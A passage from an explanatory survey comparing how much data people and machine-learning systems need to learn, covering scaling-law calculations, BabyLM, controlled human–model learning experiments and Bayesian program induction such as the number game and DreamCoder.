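| Arrow keys reversed, or gravity pulling sideways | About 3 minutes each |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the monster | 6.1 minutes |
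| The same confusing background, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden together | 20 minutes |

Knowing what keys and ladders are for helped players, but less than two more general assumptions did: that distinct objects are worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. With all the visual cues hidden, players wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, instead of about three. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, which suggests the 20-minute average understates the difficulty.

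Prior knowledge therefore explains much of people's speed, but the same study suggests it doesn't explain all of it. The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with a reinforcement learning agent. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the researchers disguised the objects. The agent, which got an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations, needed about 4 million with or without the disguise. The disguise cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. In the full game, hiding everything slowed people elevenfold. If it did the same in the small game, they would need 33,000 key presses, still about 120 times fewer than the agent.

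That remainder doesn't measure how much better the human learning method is, because even these players still had useful knowledge. They knew that arrow keys move a character, that things fall and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version that reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and had great trouble finishing it themselves despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. They did not compare human play on this version with the agent's. The agent was also a 2018 design, and newer ones such as EfficientZero need far less play.

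The agent didn't start entirely from scratch either, because its network had a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike. It took nearly twice as long when the researchers removed those similarities. Prior knowledge can also mislead a learner. In another small game, with a princess on the screen and rewards hidden elsewhere, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward.

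### Replayed, imagined and borrowed experience

EfficientZero and the Dreamer agents need less real experience because they also learn from replayed and simulated play. It isn't obvious whether simulated play should count as data.

Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count as data, at least in comparisons with people. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Suppose a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and imagined the other 39,999,900. Byrnes would find this interesting but would still want to know about the 40 million. People can also replay a memory or play chess in their heads, but they mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings while they do, so imagined practice uses up some of the lifetime they have for real experience.

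For a company whose robot breaks when it falls, however, the number of real attempts is what matters, because simulated falls use only computing time.

Driving raises several of these questions at once. Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that self-driving companies have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data, even if we count the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world. One objection, from the online essay, is that a car's computer can hold only a small network, and small networks need more data. Tesla's widely used version has 16 gigabytes of memory, while companies often run leading language models on machines with more than 1,000.

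Byrnes answers with a thought experiment. If the teenager's head start were the whole explanation, a developer could let a general-purpose learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then give it 30 hours in a car. That would be far easier than what the self-driving companies have done, but no existing program can do it. The essay's author agrees that some ideas are still missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing EfficientZero design could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means continuous driving, it is nearly 900 times the teenager's 20 hours, though much less than 16 years. Byrnes's experiment would be informative because it would give both learners a long general education and then count only the driving lessons.

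### Whether a much larger model would need less data

Larger models usually learn more from the same text, and the human brain is larger than any current model. Patel estimates that it has about 100 trillion connections, compared with roughly 5 trillion weights in a leading model. If each connection does about as much as one weight, size might explain why people need less data.

A scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data, gives a way to check. The best-known comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla law after the model they built:

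loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a is about 0.34 and b is about 0.28.

Training costs computing roughly in proportion to N × D, so with a fixed budget, a model with 1% more weights can train on about 1% fewer tokens. The extra weights shrink the size term by about a% of itself, and the missing tokens raise the data term by about b% of itself. At the best split, called compute-optimal, the two changes cancel:

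a × (size term) = b × (data term)

The size term is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, of the data term. Suppose limited data adds 0.100 to the loss. Limited size adds 0.082, and the two together add 0.182. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so it could reach the same loss with a data term of 0.182, which is 1.82 times as large as before. Because the data term depends on D^0.28, the model could do this with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. In general, the saving is:

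(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that size cannot explain a gap of thousands or more.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the original data from a chart and found that the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1 times.

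The choice of starting model matters more. Developers often train models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has more to gain from growing because its size term is large. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the corrected formula implies that an infinitely large model would need about 460 billion tokens, a saving of about 33 times. That is still 2,300 times Patel's figure for a person. These results are a rough extrapolation, since the models used to fit the formula trained on no more than 500 billion tokens.

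The formula also assumes that size and data affect the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this assumption makes the predicted loss wrong by several percent when size is very large relative to data, or data relative to size. They got better predictions by adding the size and data terms and raising the sum to a power. Two models with the same loss must still have the same sum, so the formula for the saving keeps its form and only the values of a and b change. The values they fitted to two collections of models give savings of 2.6 to 8.6 times.

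The brain is also far outside the range of these studies. In Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstruction, the formula failed on five models with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per weight. A person with 200 million words and 100 trillion connections has 0.000002 words per connection. The calculation shows only that enlarging current models, trained in the usual way on text they see about once, would not make them nearly as data-efficient as people, though a different way of training might.

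### Training on a human-sized supply of text

Several groups have tried to find one, because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens, also Patel's figure for a person, and used as much computing power as was useful.

At first, more computing helped only up to a point. Repeating the text too often or making the model too large caused overfitting, in which the model learned accidental details of the training text and became worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, although the Chinchilla law predicts that a larger model always does better. Much stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, fixed the problem. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount.

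Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, an arrangement called an ensemble. They measured the improvement by how much data the standard method would need to reach the same loss. To match an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each, it would need 3.75 times as much. They estimated that this figure would rise to 5.17 with unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models. In March 2026, QLabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold reduction in data, from an ensemble that matched a standard model's results with 100 million tokens instead of a billion.

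These savings partly overlap with the one from the scaling law, because Kim and colleagues' standard method already used large models and repeated text. Even multiplying the tenfold saving by the 33-fold one would reduce the data needed only 330-fold, and the 15-trillion-token model would still need over 200 times as much language as a person.

Repeating text more carefully also helps. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as new text, but the benefit fell quickly after that. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) increased the number of useful passes by updating the weights after smaller batches of text and regrouping the documents before each pass, among other changes. A model with 1.5 billion weights then kept improving for 32 passes, and one with 153 million for 240. However, training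 with small batches is slow because each update can start only after the previous one finishes. Min estimates that training a model with 70 billion weights this way on 10 trillion tokens could take over 20 years.

Other studies found limits that depend on the training method. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that strong weight decay removed about 70% of the harm from overfitting in models with up to a billion weights, trained for up to 16 passes over their data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that with a fixed supply of text, larger models and additional passes both eventually stop helping.

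The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, is closer to the conditions of childhood. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models via Implicit Structure* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear about 2 to 7 million words a year. By that estimate, the larger limit equals at least 14 years of listening.

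At first, entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that scores rose strongly with the amount of computing used. For the 2025 competition, the organisers limited the total number of words a model could process, including repeats, to a billion, or 100 million in the smaller category, because children don't hear the same conversation hundreds of times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries changed the network's design or what it was trained to do. Many entrants tried arranging the text into a curriculum, but this was not among the most effective approaches.

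The results depend heavily on what the tests measure. In the first competition, the tests included grammar and basic language understanding, and the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words. Models can apparently learn grammar without a huge amount of text. At least with current methods, they do need a huge amount to learn new tasks from context, whereas a teenager who has heard 100 million words can learn a card game from a page of rules. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the 2025 models with prompts alone, without examples or fine-tuning, but concluded that 100 million words were too few for reliable in-context learning. They cite evidence that the parts of a network needed for it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

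BabyLM has also tested whether pictures help. In 2024, no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models, and in 2025 image-and-text models were still difficult to train. This is weak evidence about the role of the senses in childhood, because a model trained on captioned photographs cannot touch objects or ask anyone questions. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 competition would add Dutch and Chinese to the previously English-only challenge.

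### Data for building a learner and data for its next skill

Patel's strongest reply to the evolution argument separates the data used to build a learner from the data it needs to learn its next skill. Even if pretraining only makes up for what evolution gave people, a pretrained model should then learn new skills from as little data as an educated person does. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but developers still hire hundreds of experts to teach a model one skill.

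Kim and colleagues took a pretrained model with 3 billion weights and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained on 4 billion tokens, raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 24% to 41%, slightly outscoring a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens. This was a 17.5-fold reduction in data, but 4 billion tokens is still 20 times the language a person meets by adulthood.

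The count is very different for in-context learning. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example, or a new programming tool after reading its manual once. For skills like these, the model needs about as much new data as a person. The online essay treats this as its best evidence that strong prior knowledge makes learning efficient in machines too. Patel's examples mostly involve changing the weights, and the essay's involve the context, so both can be right. But a lesson in the context normally lasts only for the session, while a person who reads the manual may remember it next month. A fair test of the next skill must therefore include a set period for which the lesson has to last.

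The table matches the count to the question.

| Question | What to count | What to keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| Is one learning method better than another? | All data from the beginning, with repeated and imagined experience listed separately | Prior knowledge, as far as possible, and the final test |
| Could someone build this learner where little data exists? | All the different data used to build it, including data used to train any model that taught it | The abilities it must end up with |
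| How quickly will a finished system learn a new job? | Only the data for that job | The test, and how long the lesson must last |
| How much costly or dangerous practice will it need? | Attempts in the real world | The standard of safety and skill |
| Can a child's experience of language teach a machine to speak? | Words heard or read, including repeats, and any sensory data | Tests suited to both children and models |

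Suppose a company has a thousand internal procedures, each described in 5,000 tokens. A new employee and a language model would both have to read 5 million tokens. The trillions of tokens used to train the model don't affect this count, although they may affect the model's price. A group building a model for a language with only 100 million words of written text has a different problem. It can build on a model trained on English, but if it trains one from scratch, the model may never develop in-context learning.

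## Teaching people and models the same material

In a controlled comparison, researchers teach people and a model the same new material and count only the data in those lessons. This avoids most arguments about how much data each had learned from beforehand.

The material must be new to both the people and the models, or one group may already know the answers. Both should get the same items in the same order, with the same feedback after each answer. The test should also include questions whose answers follow from the lesson but were not stated in it. For example, someone who learns that Ann is taller than Bob should also know that Bob is shorter than Ann, and a test that only repeats the first sentence would not measure this.

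### Five chess players

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) met these requirements with invented rankings of how well five figures from American history played chess: Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy. People and language models know all five names, but there are no established facts about which of them would win. The three presidents always ranked first, third and fifth. Einstein and Presley ranked second and fourth, with Einstein ahead in half of the rankings, as most people would expect, and Presley ahead in the other half.

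The lesson covered only neighbours in the ranking. Suppose the order is Kennedy, Einstein, Lincoln, Presley, Roosevelt. The learner sees "Kennedy is better at chess than Einstein" and "Kennedy is worse at chess than Einstein", answers true or false to each, and then sees the correct answer. The names in a pair always appear in the same order, so the four neighbouring pairs make eight statements.

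The test had 40 statements covering all ten possible pairs. Eight came from the lesson, and another eight swapped the names, as in "Einstein is worse at chess than Kennedy". The other 24 compared people who were not neighbours, such as Kennedy and Presley, so the learner had to connect several parts of the lesson.

Han and McClelland recruited 72 people, who went through the eight statements 20 times, with breaks for simple arithmetic. The researchers dropped anyone who scored below 80% over the last four rounds, which left 54 people. They also taught the same statements to three language models in two ways: fine-tuning for 75 rounds, and in-context learning, with five rounds of statements and answers kept in the model's context during the test.

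In-context learning was the fastest, passing 90% on the lesson within two rounds. People took about ten rounds and fine-tuning took 35. On the test, people scored 90% when Einstein ranked above Presley and 86% when he ranked below. The fine-tuned models scored 79% and 73%. In-context learning scored higher than fine-tuning but lower than people, and its answers about non-neighbours depended more on whether the ranking matched expectations.

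The fine-tuned models got every lesson statement right, while people got about 97% right at the end of the lesson. But when the names were swapped, the models did no better than chance. Fine-tuning had made "true" or "false" more likely after particular sentences, and nothing in the training depended on how the models would answer the reversed ones. Lampinen and Chaudhry's fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation that belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, but eight sentences about chess provide little connected knowledge.

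The models' weak scores on non-neighbours largely reflect their inability to reverse a statement, because Han and McClelland ordered the names so that every such comparison required at least one reversal.

### People who made a list

After the test, participants wrote down the full ranking and rated how much they had kept it in mind. Although nobody had suggested it, 29 of the 54 participants said they had used the ranking quite a bit or a great deal while learning. Han and McClelland use the term "rankers" for these participants, who had combined four separate pairs into one list.

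Rankers scored about 10 percentage points higher than the others, and the difference was largest for non-neighbours. They also took about the same time over every kind of question, while the others slowed down when the names were swapped or when they had to connect several pairs. With a list, a person only has to compare two positions, rather than recall the right pairs and join them up again for each question.

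Rankers were also much more likely to write the ranking down correctly. The odds were about 17 times higher for those who had kept it in mind while learning. This matters more than the difference in scores between people and models, because it suggests that a single step, reorganising what they have learned into a compact form, can let people both use a lesson flexibly and state it.

The evidence for this is only correlational. People rated their own strategies after the test, so those who did well might have been more likely to remember making a list. Keener participants might also have been more likely both to make a list and to score highly. A stronger experiment would randomly assign half of the participants to make a list.

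Han and McClelland tried something similar with a model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the finished ranking as a single line instead of the separate statements, and it answered almost perfectly and wrote about the same amount of reasoning for each question. It also did well when given only the statements relevant to each question, but it wrote more reasoning when it had more pairs to connect. The model could therefore use a ranking, but it apparently did not build one from the 50 statements in its context, even when the prompt asked it to reason before answering.

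The three models, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek 67B, are about two years old and have roughly 70 billion weights each. Current models reason much better, and one that works through the problem step by step should have little trouble putting five names in order when all the statements are in front of it. The fine-tuning result is less likely to be out of date, because it concerns what a model's weights retain from a few repeated sentences. A newer model might still compensate by recalling those sentences and reasoning from them before it answers.

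### Asking a model for its rule

Some models can state what they have inferred when asked. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reused an experiment that other researchers had run on people in 2016. Learners had to work out the meaning of an invented adjective such as "wudsy". They saw up to five objects at a time, decided which were wudsy, and then saw the correct answers. Of the 112 rules used to define the adjectives, 34 depended only on the object itself ("blue or small"), while the other 78 also depended on the rest of the set ("the same shape as a yellow object"). People saw pictures, while the models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle".

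For the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 gave the right label 99% of the time on the simpler rules, compared with 93% for people. On the harder rules, GPT-4 scored 74% and people scored 79%. A much smaller model, Gemma 7B, was close to people on both.

Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule each time before labelling a new set. On the simpler rules, its stated rules agreed with 96.3% of its labels. The people in the 2016 experiment generally described their rules much less specifically than they seemed to apply them. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) draws a sharper contrast, saying that some language models gave coherent reports and the human participants did not. It also reports that two Llama models, with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, did better than GPT-4.

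This counts against the view that people can explain what they learn and models cannot, but it is weak as a comparison with people. The 2016 researchers did not analyse the descriptions they collected, so Loo and colleagues had no human figures to compare with GPT-4's. The 2016 participants may also have had little reason to explain themselves carefully. In Chopra's experiment, where a student's score depended on the explanation, people taught each other logical rules with only a small loss of accuracy.

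GPT-4's high agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Because it wrote the rule first, it may simply have followed its own statement when it labelled the objects. That would not show that it could report a rule it was already using. ("Getting a model to state what training taught it, and testing the statement" covers ways to tell these apart.)

The rules GPT-4 stated were also usually wrong. By the end, it had stated a correct version of 15 of the 34 simpler rules and none of the 78 harder ones. For the rule "a circle or blue, but not both", its final answer was circles that were large and green or medium and yellow, which fitted only 71% of the examples it had seen. Having to state a rule also seemed to lower the accuracy of its labels, from 99% to 93% on the simpler rules and from 74% to 69% on the harder ones.

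Still, a wrong rule that matches the learner's behaviour is useful, because a teacher can see the mistake and correct it. GPT-4 had been prompted to look for a rule, whereas Han and McClelland's rankers made their list without being asked. So people and models may differ more in what they do unprompted than in what they can put into words.

### One task at a time, or both together

The order of training can determine whether people or models learn better. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, asked people to plant trees in two virtual gardens. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness. Leafiness determined how well a tree grew in one garden and branchiness in the other, but participants had to discover this from the results. Everyone had 200 trials in each garden. One group finished the first garden before starting the second,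 while others switched every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. Everyone then took the same test, with new trees, no feedback and the gardens in random order.

People who had switched gardens only once did best. They beat the randomly mixed group even on test trials where the garden had just changed, although they had almost no practice at switching. People in the mixed group tended to blend the two rules, judging trees in both gardens by a combination of leafiness and branchiness.

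Neural networks, unlike people, learned better from mixed training, which soon gave them nearly perfect scores in both gardens. When they trained on one garden at a time, their performance in the first fell to chance after they learned the second, a clear case of catastrophic forgetting. A researcher who tested only one training order could have concluded that either people or networks were better at learning two tasks, depending on the order chosen.

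Flesch and colleagues repeated the experiment with diagonal rules, which combine leafiness and branchiness. The human groups now scored similarly. People who had learned one garden at a time still separated the two rules more accurately, but they made more random slips.

Prior knowledge also mattered. For the one-feature rules, participants who had arranged the trees by leafiness and branchiness before training gained the most from learning one garden at a time. Flesch and colleagues gave the networks a similar advantage by first training another network to compress each picture of a tree into two numbers, which came to represent leafiness and branchiness. Networks that started from this compressed description forgot less of the first garden, but they still forgot a good deal.

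Networks can be made to learn more like people. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, built a network that learned two tasks in sequence without forgetting and, like people, did worse when the tasks were mixed. One change was to make the signal for the current task fade slowly, so when the tasks switched often, some of the previous task's signal remained and the network confused the two.

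People learn better when lessons are kept separate rather than mixed, and this holds for stories as well as pictures. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, people read 200 short stories and predicted what would happen next. Each story's opening location indicated which of two patterns it would follow. Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, found that mixing two tasks hurt people's performance more when the tasks had similar structures.

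### When people forget as networks do

Similar tasks can interfere even when people learn them separately. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) gave each person a "twin", a small neural network trained on the same items in the same order. Both had to learn where six imaginary plants grew on a circular dial in summer and in winter. A plant's winter position was always a fixed angle from its summer position, for example 120° clockwise.

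After ten rounds, six new plants appeared without notice that the task had changed. The angle stayed the same for one group, changed by 30° for another, and changed by 180° for a third. The experiment then brought back the original plants, with feedback only on their summer positions, to test which angle people would use for winter.

Ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden much of the forgetting. Holton and colleagues calculated accuracy as:

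accuracy = 1 − (error in degrees / 180)

If the first angle was 120° and the second 150°, someone who wrongly used the second angle for an old plant would be off by 30° and still score 83%. So the researchers also used the spread of each learner's answers to estimate how likely the learner was to be using the second angle.

Networks whose angle changed by 30° learned the second task quickly, but then used the new angle for the old plants too. Those whose angle changed by 180° learned the second task more slowly and retained the first. The networks learned the similar rule by adjusting the internal features they already used, which overwrote the old rule, but developed separate features for the opposite rule.

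People showed the same pattern on average, but they differed more from one another. Of the 80 people in the 30° group who had learned the second angle, 38 used it for the old plants, and 42 went back to the first angle. Holton and colleagues call those 38 people lumpers and the other 42 splitters. When the new plants appeared, lumpers lost 6 points of accuracy and splitters lost 21. Lumpers were also more accurate on a plant whose winter position they had never seen (81% against 69%), while splitters were better at remembering individual summer positions (67% against 60%).

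Networks could behave like either kind, depending on the size of their starting weights. Networks with small starting weights shared features between tasks, as lumpers seem to, while those with large ones kept the tasks more separate. The experiment recorded only behaviour, so it is unknown whether people's brains differ in the same way. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* studied both brains and networks, and also found interference between tasks that were similar but not identical.

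These results weaken the common claim that networks forget and people do not. They may differ from the garden experiment's results partly because every trial in that experiment included a picture of the garden, from which people could tell which rule to use, whereas Holton's participants had only the plants to go by. But Holton's experiment took about 35 minutes, which may have been too short for the brain's slower ways of protecting memories to work.

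### Repetition and variety

The mix of examples affects whether a learner memorises answers or finds a rule. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) showed people a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with a picture in the centre that matched one in the ring. The correct digit was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. Participants could discover this rule or memorise which digit went with which picture.

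The researchers varied how often each picture came up. The picture in nth place for popularity appeared in proportion to:

1 / n^α

Every picture is equally common when α is 0, while one picture takes up about 92% of the trials when α is 4. Some test trials used new pictures, so only the rule could help. Others showed a familiar picture in the centre but not in the ring, so only memory could help.

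| Training | People's score when only the rule helps | People's score when only memory helps |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures equally common (α = 0) | 86% | 7% |
| One picture dominates (α = 4) | 17% | 97% |

Guessing would give about 10%. Small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, behaved almost the same way as people, and both switched from the rule to memory when α was about 1. When half the training was varied and half was repetitive, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 networks learned to use both methods.

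People and networks differed when the two halves came one after the other. People who had the varied half first did better on new pictures than those who had the repetitive half first, and remembered familiar ones just as well. The networks lost whichever method they had learned first. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield had predicted the human result, but there was only weak evidence that order affected how well people learned both methods together, and the other orders they tried did not differ significantly from one another. Their networks were also tiny and trained from scratch, so a large pretrained model might respond differently.

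### What can spoil a comparison

Unequal prior knowledge is hard to avoid. Flesch and colleagues gave their networks 10,000 trials per garden and people only 200, because the networks began with random weights while the adults had been looking at trees all their lives. The 50-fold difference is therefore weak evidence of which learns better. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested people and 86 pretrained networks on natural images, and both found the relevant features within a few trials. Changing the format can also give one learner an advantage. Loo and colleagues showed people pictures but described the objects to the models in words, which gave the models a list of the relevant features that people had to pick out for themselves.

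Researchers often exclude people who fail to learn, and in three of these studies they excluded about a quarter of the people they recruited.

| Study | People recruited | People kept | Main reason for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and McClelland | 72 | 54 | Scored below 80% at the end of the lesson |
| Flesch and colleagues | 768 | 583 | Scored 55% or less on the final test |
| Holton and colleagues | 417 | 305 | Did no better than chance at the end of the first task, or used aids such as pen and paper |

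Whether this is fair depends on the research question. Han and McClelland wanted to know what learners could do with a lesson after learning it, so it made sense to leave out people who had not learned it. Their results do not show how well people in general would do. If the 18 people they excluded had guessed every answer, the human averages would have been about 83% and 75%, only 4 and 2 points above the fine-tuned models. Excluding people for low scores on the final test, as Flesch and colleagues did, is riskier because if one way of teaching makes more people fail, removing them makes that method look better than it is. A study should report results with and without the excluded people, and apply the same rule to the models.

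Poor training settings can make a model look worse than it is. Han and McClelland tried only eight combinations of two fine-tuning settings, and they limit their claim about the difference in speed between people and fine-tuning to the settings they used. With a different learning rate, the models might have needed far fewer than 35 rounds. Slow training is less likely to explain the failure on reversed names, since the models had learned the lesson perfectly.

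Prompts can also affect the results. Loo and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well as people on the wudsy task, while an earlier study had found that it did much worse than people on the same task. Loo and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts, or an update to GPT-4 between the two studies, may explain the difference. A failure under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do a task, and researchers should use practice material to choose prompts and training settings before seeing the real test results.

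People and models should also be tested under the same memory conditions. Han and McClelland's in-context models had all 50 statements and answers in context during the test, but people had to rely on memory after a break of 20 arithmetic questions. Letting people keep notes would make the comparison fairer. To test whether the learning lasted, the researchers would instead have to clear the models' context and retest both people and models a week later.

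## Inferring a rule from a few examples

Some people in Han and McClelland's chess experiment turned separate facts into one short list that they could use and write down. A machine can be designed to do something similar by proposing rules in words or code, checking each one against the examples, and keeping those that fit best. A few examples can be enough because the machine only has to choose one rule from a set of sensible candidates. A person can also read the result. The idea is as old as AI research, but for decades it worked only on small, carefully prepared problems because there were so many possible rules.

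### The number game

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* studies this kind of inference with a simple game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100, according to a hidden rule. The learner sees a few accepted numbers, drawn at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

Suppose the first number is 16. The rule might be "powers of two", which has 6 members (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), or "even numbers", which has 50. Suppose also that the learner starts out thinking "even numbers" is ten times likelier, because it is the more familiar idea. Bayes' rule combines this starting opinion with the evidence:

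P(rule | examples) = P(examples | rule) × P(rule) / P(examples)

P(rule) is the prior, the probability of the rule before any examples. P(examples | rule) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if the rule is true. P(examples) is the same for every rule, so it cancels when the learner compares two of them:

new odds = old odds × ratio of the likelihoods

A randomly chosen power of two is 16 with probability 1/6, and a randomly chosen even number is 16 with probability 1/50. The ratio is 50/6, or about 8.3, so the odds of "powers of two" over "even numbers" rise from 0.1 to 0.83. Each further example that fits both rules multiplies the odds by about 8.3.

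| Examples seen | Odds of "powers of two" against "even numbers" | Chance that 10 also belongs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 0.83 to 1 | 55% |
| 16, 8 | 6.9 to 1 | 13% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 480 to 1 | 0.2% |

The last column is the average of the two rules' predictions, weighted by each rule's probability. Since 10 is even but not a power of two, its chance of belonging is the probability of "even numbers". A learner that averages this way never has to commit to one rule too early.

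Tenenbaum calls the preference for smaller sets the size principle. If the rule were "even numbers", four random examples would be unlikely to all be powers of two.

The eight people who played the game behaved much like this. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 6, and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples.

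The same arithmetic explains the gradual fall. "Numbers from 16 to 23" has 8 members and "numbers from 15 to 24" has 10, so four examples favour the narrower range by only (10/8)^4, or 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping ranges therefore remain plausible, and averaging over them produces a gradual decline on both sides. Tenenbaum's full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest fitting rule accounted for 47%.

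The calculation depends on how the examples were chosen. If the learner had picked 16, 8, 2 and 64 itself and asked whether each belonged, four yeses would be equally likely under both rules, so "even numbers" would still be ten times more probable. A learner that misjudges how its examples were chosen can therefore be very confident in the wrong rule.

### Rules written as programs

Tenenbaum's model chose among 5,083 rules fixed in advance, which covered every range of consecutive numbers and 33 mathematical properties. It explains how to choose among ideas a learner already has. To produce new ideas, a learner can build rules from smaller parts. Programming languages are a natural way to do this because a few basic operations can combine into infinitely many programs. A simple prior assigns higher probability to shorter programs.

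*Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) reviews models that use programs in this way. Some programs determine whether something belongs to a category, like the rules in the number game. Others generate new examples of the category, with some random variation.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) applied the second kind to handwritten characters. Its method, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the smaller movements within each stroke, and where each stroke starts relative to earlier ones. Running the program twice gives two slightly different drawings, as when a person writes the same letter twice.

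The system first learned from 30 alphabets how many strokes characters tend to have and which movements usually follow which. When it is given a new character, a fast image-processing step produces several programs, each describing a way a pen could have drawn it, and a slower search improves the best ones. To decide whether a second image shows the same character, the system adjusts these programs to fit that image and calculates how probable they make it.

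In the main test, a learner saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another example of it among 20 characters. The error rate was 4.5% for people, 3.3% for the program learner, 13.5% for a standard image-recognition network, and 8.0% for a network designed to learn from single examples. After training on five alphabets instead of 30, the program learner still had an error rate of about 4%, while the standard network's rose above 22%. Human judges who tried to tell the program learner's drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

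The comparison was not quite equal, because the program learner had recordings of people's pen strokes from the 30 alphabets, while the networks learned only from images. The researchers had also built into the program learner the knowledge that pen strokes produce characters. The programs leave out features a person would mention when describing a character, such as symmetry, parallel lines or the optional crossbar on a 7.

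Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) went further with *DreamCoder*, a system that adds to its own programming language. DreamCoder receives a collection of tasks, each with a few examples, such as lists of numbers before and after sorting. It then repeats three phases. While "awake", it searches for programs that solve the tasks, starting with those that a neural network rates as most promising. In the first "sleep" phase, it looks for code that its solutions share and stores a piece as a new function in a library if doing so reduces the combined length of the library and all the solutions. In the second sleep phase, it trains its neural network on past solutions and on problems it invents by running random programs from the library.

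The library matters because the difficulty of the search grows roughly as:

number of choices at each step ^ number of steps

In an example from Ellis and colleagues, DreamCoder learned to sort a list. After six rounds of learning, it found a program with five function calls that takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The same program needs 32 calls in the original language. If the learner had 10 functions to choose from at the start and 30 after building its library, the search would shrink from 10^32 possibilities to 30^5, or about 24 million. Ellis and colleagues estimate that blind search in the original language would take more than 10^72 years, while DreamCoder took less than ten minutes.

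Within one subject, what DreamCoder learns has all three properties. It learns a function from five to ten examples, builds new functions on old ones, much as people did in Zhao's experiment with stripes and spots, and stores the result as readable code. Training on past solutions keeps its neural network from forgetting them. But the system needs a suitable starting language and a varied set of practice tasks for each subject, and it worked repeatedly through 109 list problems to build a library of about 20 functions. Later researchers have used programs to represent whole environments (see "Learning an unfamiliar environment by acting in it").

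### Language models as a source of rules

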